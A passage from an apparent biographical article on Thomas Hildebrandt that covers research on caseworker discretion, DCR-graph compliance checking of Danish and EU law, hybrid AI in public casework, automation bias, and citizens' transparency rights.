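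Petersen and colleagues' main finding was that this discretion is largely collaborative. Social workers took doubtful cases to weekly team meetings, partly to keep treatment consistent across caseworkers. Most action plans cost money, so they needed a manager's approval. Social workers drew on shared practice even in decisions that looked individual. When a 16-year-old girl had to leave her foster family, her social worker suggested a room of her own with financial support, and justified this by citing other 16-year-olds whom the municipality had housed outside the home.

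The researchers used these findings to argue against what they called the myth that discretion is subjective and random. Their evidence shows that social workers consult each other, but it doesn't show that they reach consistent decisions, because nobody compared how different social workers would decide the same case. Some practices did vary. For example, each social worker had their own system for filing documents, and one admitted that finding a particular document could take a long time.

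The study also covered a programme with more and stricter rules, which 13 of the department's 35 social workers were trying out. They had 15 to 20 cases each instead of 35, but had to follow up on a new plan within three weeks rather than three months. They said they were as busy as before and had less say over how they organised their work, though the room for judgement within each decision had not shrunk.

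Petersen and colleagues concluded that software should let people use a rule as a "script" to follow or a "map" to consult, depending on the situation. A DCR condition normally gives less flexibility than that, so whoever draws the graph has to decide in advance which rules are strict enough to be conditions. Anette Petersen developed the subject in her doctoral thesis, *Discretion and Public Digitalisation* (2021), which Hildebrandt co-supervised. In three years of fieldwork in two municipalities, she again found discretion to be collaborative and negotiated.

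### Laws written for automation

Danish policy was moving in the opposite direction. In January 2018 every party in parliament agreed that new laws should be "digital-ready", and the government planned to make this compulsory from July. Lawmakers would have to consider automated case processing when drafting laws. Under one of the policy's seven principles, objective criteria such as age, address or income are preferable to a caseworker's judgement.

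Justesen and Plesner's *Fra skøn til algoritme* ("From discretion to algorithm", 2018) examined the policy through interviews with 36 public managers, including some at the Agency for Digitisation, which had helped shape it. Most were optimistic, arguing that a computer treats citizens alike wherever they live, costs less and frees staff for difficult cases. They pictured most cases travelling along an automated "motorway", with people handling only those on the side roads.

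Some of the managers also saw new risks. One said that a caseworker who is bad at law might send out 200 decisions a year, while a small software error can give 250,000 people the wrong result. Another pointed out that legislators create exceptions because simple rules sometimes treat people unreasonably, so removing the exceptions means accepting those results. Staff also no longer had their own cases to follow from start to finish, and they spent more time explaining automated decisions by telephone and cleaning up after errors. Justesen and Plesner called this compensation work and argued that people tend to overlook it when they talk about efficiency. They interviewed only managers and did not measure how much time automation saved or added.

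Hildebrandt's approach avoids part of this criticism. Digital-ready legislation changes the law to suit the computer, whereas a DCR graph is supposed to represent the law as it stands, exceptions included, and leave the decision to a person. But if several municipalities use the same graph of a statute, a misreading in it still affects all their cases. Petersen and colleagues also warned that under digital-ready legislation, social workers who have to match people to a fixed set of required information may lose sight of the person. A long checklist could have the same effect.

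### From statute to reference model

López and colleagues, who include Hildebrandt, worked out how to represent a statute and check a process against it. They draw one DCR graph for an article of law, called a reference model, and another for the organisation's own process. Keeping the two apart means that a change in the law does not require a new process model, and one reference model can serve many organisations. The method has four steps:

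1. A compliance officer with legal training identifies the events in the article and the rules between them.
2. The officer matches each legal event to an event in the organisation's process.
3. The legal rules, with their events renamed to fit, are merged with the process graph.
4. An algorithm tests whether the merged graph is a refinement of the legal rules, meaning that it allows nothing they forbid.

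Their example is Article 21(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people object to the processing of their personal data. The reference model has three events: *process data*, *object* and *stop processing*. Processing is a condition for objecting, and stopping is a response to an objection. The process they checked comes from the construction industry, where a subcontractor submits a request to be paid for extra work. They matched processing data to submitting the request, objecting to cancelling it, and stopping to deleting it. Under the resulting rule, the project manager must eventually delete a request once the subcontractor cancels it.

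If the organisation's graph also had an arrow by which cancelling excludes deletion, a cancelled case could end without a deletion. The legal rule alone would not allow this, so the process would fail the check. The real process passed this check and another on notifying people about the use of their data, but failed one against an internal rule setting a 60-day limit on requests.

The example also shows how much the check depends on the officer, since a process that passes is consistent with the officer's model of the law, which may differ from the law itself. Article 21 lets an organisation continue processing if it can demonstrate compelling legitimate grounds or needs the data for legal claims, but the three-event model leaves out these exceptions. Treating the cancellation of a payment request as an objection to data processing is also legally debatable.

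The formal test is also weaker than López and colleagues' definition of compliance, which requires that the law permit everything the process allows. The test first merges the legal rules into the process, so a process with no rule about deletion would pass because the merger supplies one. Passing therefore guarantees lawful behaviour only if the organisation runs the merged graph. López and colleagues also extended the earlier quick test for safe rule changes to graphs with deadlines, so designers can check compliance quickly if they avoid including or excluding legally regulated events. The method covers self-contained articles about procedure, and López and colleagues left data and links between laws for later work.

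Two municipalities tried this approach. Syddjurs modelled articles of the Danish social services act to build a new process for supporting young people with special needs. Genoa, in Italy, modelled regional construction law to check how it already issued building permits. The models ranged from 4 events and 12 relations to 86 events and 125 relations for a single article.

Users in both places valued being able to trace a step in the process back to the law, and some discovered lawful routes they had not known about. They also found large models hard to understand. When official guidelines described a fixed procedure, copying them into the model could make it stricter than the statute. The software did not support matching legal events to process events, and it did not explain why a check had failed. López and colleagues reported this feedback without numbers, so it is more useful for identifying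 problems than for measuring success.

### EcoKnow's results

The project's main trial also took place in Syddjurs. Hildebrandt, Abbad Andaloussi and colleagues (2020), in *EcoKnow*, reported that researchers and municipal staff developed an open-source case manager there in six months. They also built a "highlighter", which links passages in a legal text to the corresponding parts of a DCR graph. In studies of how well end users understood the tools, the highlighter helped domain experts formalise their reading of a text and trace each rule to its source. The six-month figure comes from one project, which had no parallel conventional development for comparison.

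Most of the other claims at the end of the project came from its partners. Kickbusch (2021) interviewed Hildebrandt for ITU's website in *Digitalt værktøj guider sagsbehandlere gennem den evigt foranderlige lovjungle* ("Digital tool guides caseworkers through the ever-changing jungle of law"). Hildebrandt said that KMD, Infoventure and several Danish municipalities had adopted the tool, and that Genoa was using it for building cases. Kickbusch gave no figures for time saved, errors avoided or money spent, and did not return to the forecast of halved budgets.

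The finished tool gives a caseworker reminders or a checklist. When someone reports concern about a child, for example, it lists the deadlines and prompts the caseworker to check for special reasons not to inform the parents. Hildebrandt stressed that the tool does not decide whether to remove the child. He called it a less glamorous but far more useful kind of AI, built by digitising the text of the law.

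This was narrower than the 2017 plan, which had included recommendations drawn from thousands of earlier cases. Kickbusch's article mentions no such feature. Hildebrandt instead singled out an EcoKnow study at a Danish job centre, which found that caseworkers keep some of what they know about unemployed people only in their heads, and that there can be good reasons not to write it down. He thought the study might lead authorities to introduce AI into that field a little more slowly.

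## AI in public decisions and his present role, up to 2026

EcoKnow's original plan paired legal rules with recommendations learned from earlier cases. Hildebrandt argued for a similar pairing on Lasse Rindom's podcast in 2024. According to the episode notes on Spreaker (*The relationship between AI technology, law, and societal impacts*), he wanted to combine AI with rule-based systems to make it more reliable and keep someone accountable, with people validating and correcting its output. He also discussed the consequences of people misinterpreting that output, and he worried that AI might undermine substantive learning and critical thinking among students and employees. These concerns are connected, because a caseworker who has never learned to assess a case unaided would struggle to correct a machine's assessment.

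### A model proposes, rules check, a person decides

A learned model gets its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions. In a hybrid system of the kind Hildebrandt described, such a model could read the case file and propose a next step or a draft decision. Software would check the proposal against explicit rules, and a caseworker would then accept, change or reject it. A DCR graph can supply these rules. If the model proposes refusing an application before the authority has heard the applicant, the software can block the refusal and point to the missing hearing. It can also warn against closing a case while an obligation is pending.

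This check can detect only errors that the rules cover and that are visible in the case record. Suppose a benefit goes to people who earn less than 15,000 kroner a month, and a language model reads a payslip for 21,000 kroner as 12,000. The rule gives the correct answer for 12,000, so every check passes and the authority grants a benefit it should have refused. An extra rule could compare the figure with the tax register, but that works only where an independent record exists. A register can't settle whether a child faces an "apparent risk", a question on which readers of the same file disagreed in the discretion study. The check also can't detect the error if whoever drew the graph misread the law.

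The caseworker has to find the remaining errors. Küçüksu and Olsen, legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen, warn in *AI i den offentlige sektor* ("AI in the public sector", 2026) of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation more or less uncritically. They think good design can reduce it, and they cite research in favour of training staff in how the system works, verifying its output externally, and offering several outputs instead of a single recommendation. A message that a proposal "satisfies all rules" could make the bias worse, because a busy caseworker might take it to mean that the facts are right too.

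### Learning rules from data and text

Rules and learning can also be combined by learning the rules from data. Cosma (2024) took this approach in *Declarative process models as explainable and verifiable Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hildebrandt supervised with Tijs Slaats. Process mining takes an event log, which records the activities in each case, and produces a process model that people can read and software can verify. The internal workings of a neural network rarely correspond to concepts a caseworker would recognise, so a separate technique is usually needed to explain its answers. Cosma still warned that any decision made with a mined model is "only as good as the learned model (and data)".

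One algorithm of this type, DisCoveR, produces DCR graphs by summarising the log and looking for regularities that it can express as rules. If a hearing came before the decision in every recorded case, for example, such an algorithm can make the hearing a condition for the decision. The resulting graph fits the log perfectly, meaning that it allows every recorded case. But the log contains only what people did, with nothing marked as forbidden. If an office once unlawfully decided a case without a hearing, a perfectly fitting graph must allow that too. A mined graph therefore describes past practice and cannot replace one drawn from the statute, though comparing the two could show where practice departs from the law.

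Cosma worked on several stages of this process:

- **Collecting the data.** A method called BERMUDA brings staff and technical experts together to work out which database entries correspond to which activities.
- **Making the graph readable.** DisCoveR tends to draw a great many arrows. Cosma and colleagues found groups of events that could share arrows, which makes the diagram smaller without making it fit the log any less well.
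- **Verifying it.** They translated DCR graphs into Petri nets, an older notation in which tokens mark the state of a process and for which mature checking tools exist. The graph and its translation are bisimilar, so conclusions about the behaviour of one carry over to the other. The translation also works for graphs with time.
- **Changing it safely.** Designers keep example sequences as tests, and software checks that later changes to the graph respect the earlier decisions about them.

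These are methods and proofs about models. They make a mined graph easier to inspect, but finding out whether caseworkers make better decisions with one would require a trial.

Language models offer another way to produce rules. Hildebrandt's publication list includes *Human-Centric Hybrid-AI for No-Code Development*, a 2025 software engineering conference paper about building software without writing program code. The commercial site OwnYourAI outlines what appears to be the paper's method. A user describes a process in ordinary language, and the system turns the description into structured scenarios written in a small specialised language. It then uses the scenarios to generate a DCR graph, which the user can simulate before putting it into use. OwnYourAI gets the full name of DCR graphs wrong, so its account is better evidence of the order of the steps than of how well they work.

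In this design the AI does its work before any case begins. That gives people time to find its mistakes, but any mistake they miss becomes part of the rules. Simulation helps because a user can recognise a wrong outcome without being able to read the graph, but it reveals only the paths someone thinks to try.

Hildebrandt also helped DCR Solutions develop language algorithms for a project on land-zone permits, which Danish landowners need for many kinds of building and changes of use in the countryside. The algorithms were meant to make complicated legal texts easier for citizens and municipal staff to understand and follow. According to the University of Copenhagen's *DCR Solutions makes legal texts easy to understand with artificial intelligence* (2024), the project grew out of a course in the AI Denmark programme. The national association of local authorities supplied forms and descriptions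 of how municipalities process the permits, and experienced lawyers advised on the development.

The university wrote that the company's technology saves organisations time and money and ensures compliance. Its article gives no error rate, does not compare the tool with staff who read the legal texts themselves, and does not explain how the algorithms work. The article also advertises the department's collaboration with businesses. It is good evidence that the project took place and of who contributed, but not that the tool interprets the law correctly.

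### What citizens may demand to see

A citizen who wants to challenge an AI-supported decision first needs to know how the system works. In *The Right to Transparency in Public Governance*, Olsen, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023) examined how far freedom of information law helps such citizens, mainly in Denmark and the EU. The article appeared online in November 2023 and in a journal issue in March 2024. It starts from the premise that transparency means different things for different technologies. For example, an authority can publish written rules for anyone to read, but most people would learn nothing from the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

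Olsen and colleagues found that freedom of information laws generally give access only to documents that already exist. If nobody has written down how a model reaches its results, the authority has nothing to hand over. Even if a description exists, the authority may be able to withhold it because it is an internal document or to protect a supplier's commercial interests. There was also no mature standard for what the documentation of an AI model should contain.

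Danish law goes a little further for databases. Section 12 of the openness act, available in English as *Act on openness in administration* (2026), lets anyone demand a description of the types of information in a database, the basis for that information and the formats used. With a few exceptions, the right covers databases that authorities use in individual cases or for public analyses. A citizen could learn that a database includes income and employment history, but the description does not have to cover how much weight a model gives to either.

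The gap is visible in a 2019 bill that allowed the Danish Working Environment Authority to use machine learning when choosing which businesses to inspect. Küçüksu and Olsen report that, according to the bill's explanatory notes, the criteria for selecting a business might not be known in advance, but it would always be clear which data the system had used, so the authority could answer a request under section 12. A business could therefore find out which data the model had used without necessarily learning why the model had picked it.

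For this reason Olsen and colleagues placed more hope in the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, because both require documentation of how AI systems work. Under the final Act, public authorities must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it, and must register its use in an EU database. People affected by a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data.

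Only the person affected has these rights to an explanation, whereas anyone can make a freedom of information request. The AI Act also exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, even in fields it otherwise treats as high-risk. A tool that only organises a file for a caseworker might therefore be exempt, although an error at that stage can still mislead the person who decides.

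### Denmark's missing legal basis

Henrik Palmer Olsen, the article's first author, wrote about the GDPR again in 2026 with Aysel Küçüksu, this time as an obstacle. They argue that Denmark has no general legal framework for using AI on personal data in casework, which leaves authorities unsure whether they may use such systems.

Between 2020 and 2022 the government, municipalities and regions started 40 "signature projects" to test AI in public services. A 2024 Deloitte evaluation covered 22 finished projects, only six of which had gone into use. Legal uncertainty was the second most common obstacle, after problems with data. Other Danish AI projects failed for reasons that legislation could not have fixed, including high costs and too many errors.

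Two opinions from the Danish Data Protection Agency contributed to the uncertainty. The first, in 2022, concerned Asta, a commercial tool that estimated how likely newly unemployed people were to need a long period of contact with the job centre. Employment law authorised a similar tool from a government agency, but the Data Protection Agency found that this authorisation did not cover Asta, and the supplier withdrew the tool. In 2023 the Data Protection Agency considered a system that the City of Copenhagen wanted to use to identify residents who might benefit from training and rehabilitation. The social services act requires municipalities to provide that help, but the agency decided that the act was not a clear enough basis for using AI to find the people who need it. It reasoned that AI can learn, find connections and draw conclusions far beyond the abilities of a caseworker, and that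 the residents concerned were vulnerable.

Küçüksu and Olsen accept that AI can reach conclusions nobody can explain, and that this may justify special rules. They object that the agency treated AI as a single category instead of examining what the Copenhagen system did. The agency also left unclear whether a law must name a particular system, a type of AI or only the task. Parliament has since authorised some uses one at a time, such as AI support for decisions on disability supplements to student grants. Küçüksu and Olsen consider this too slow and prefer a general AI law for the public sector that lets ministers add detailed rules.

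The agency's reasoning applies much less well to a hand-drawn DCR graph, which does not learn or search for connections. Rule-based systems are already common in Danish administration. But if a language model starts proposing decisions alongside the rules, the question of a legal basis probably arises again.

Finnish law similarly allows fully automated decisions only in cases that need no discretion, and only by rule-based systems. Machine learning may support a human decision. Küçüksu and Olsen think Denmark should consider this distinction because rules make it easier to follow how the law leads to a decision, but they see strong arguments for technology-neutral wording, since hybrid systems already exist. In the payslip example, a rule decides the case, but a learned model supplies the fact that determines the result, so calling the whole system "rule-based" would hide its reliance on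 that model, which is its weakest point.

Having a person make the final decision does not remove the legal difficulty either. The GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a specific legal basis allows them. In a 2023 case about the German credit-rating company Schufa, the Court of Justice held that an automated score can itself count as such a decision if it plays a decisive role in what follows. Küçüksu and Olsen believe the ruling is relevant to public authorities too, though nobody yet knows exactly when a recommendation becomes decisive. The people Hildebrandt wants to validate and correct AI therefore need the time and authority to disagree with it.

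In February 2026 the Agency for Digitisation published a draft law on AI and personal data in public administration, but the government dropped it when an election was called. In August the Danish Ombudsman began asking selected municipalities about their chatbots, voicebots and tools for casework, according to the European Network of Ombudsmen's *The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities’ use of AI for case processing* (2026).

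### Standards and research projects

Hildebrandt has also worked on the documentation problem through technical standards. Spreaker named him in 2024 as the main author of a Danish publicly available specification on AI for decision support in the public sector. He was also on the advisory board of the D-seal, a Danish quality seal for the responsible and secure use of data. If authorities follow a standard on what to record about an AI system, they create documents that citizens can ask to see, although the exemptions for commercial and internal material would still apply.

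Hildebrandt belongs to the AI committee of Danish Standards, the national standards body. A 2025 biography, *Thomas Hildebrandt*, describes him as contributing to national, European and global standards. A speaker biography of the same title can be read as crediting him with leading the development of the standards behind the EU's AI rules. The first description is safer, because many countries and experts help develop such standards.

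His research on DCR graphs continued in PAPRiCaS, a project on programming foundations for privacy, accountability and robustness. The Independent Research Fund Denmark funds the project, which also paid for part of Cosma's doctorate. Hildebrandt's papers from 2023 and 2024 deal with related problems, such as keeping data confidential in DCR graphs and monitoring smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain.

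Nordasil, a collaboration with the university's Faculty of Law, applies data science to migration law. Asylum cases often depend on whether officials believe the applicant, which procedural rules cannot settle. The University of Copenhagen's *Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen interviewed for Uniavisen on AI and Asylum Law* (2025) describes a newer project on this question, for which the Villum Foundation provided 12 million kroner. Its researchers hope to detect bias in asylum decisions with a transparent AI model. Gammeltoft-Hansen leads the project in collaboration with Thomas Moeslund of Aalborg University, so it is not counted here as Hildebrandt's.

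### Present posts

Hildebrandt remains a professor at DIKU. By 2025 he was no longer head of the Software, Data, People and Society section.

An earlier biography called Hildebrandt head of an "upcoming" master's programme for data stewards. *Godkendelse af ny kandidatuddannelse i Data Stewardship (København)* ("Approval of a new master's programme in Data Stewardship"), a letter of 22 June 2026 from the minister responsible for universities (Egelund, 2026), authorised the University of Copenhagen to offer the programme, on condition that it create the places within the limits on international student numbers. Hildebrandt's role in the programme is unconfirmed. The degree is taught in English and carries 75 credits; a normal academic year is 60. It is open to graduates in subjects as different as law, history and biology.

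The University of Copenhagen's *About the programme* describes a data steward as the link between an organisation's infrastructure, its data and the people who want to use them. The programme covers data management, data security and law. The page names no head of programme, and the 2025 biography does not mention the post. The application deadlines for a September start are in January and March, so with a June approval the earliest likely intake is September 2027.

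Hildebrandt is also part of the Data Quality for AI programme, which runs from 2026 to 2028 at the Pioneer Centre for AI, a Danish research centre. His profile there lists no other programmes.
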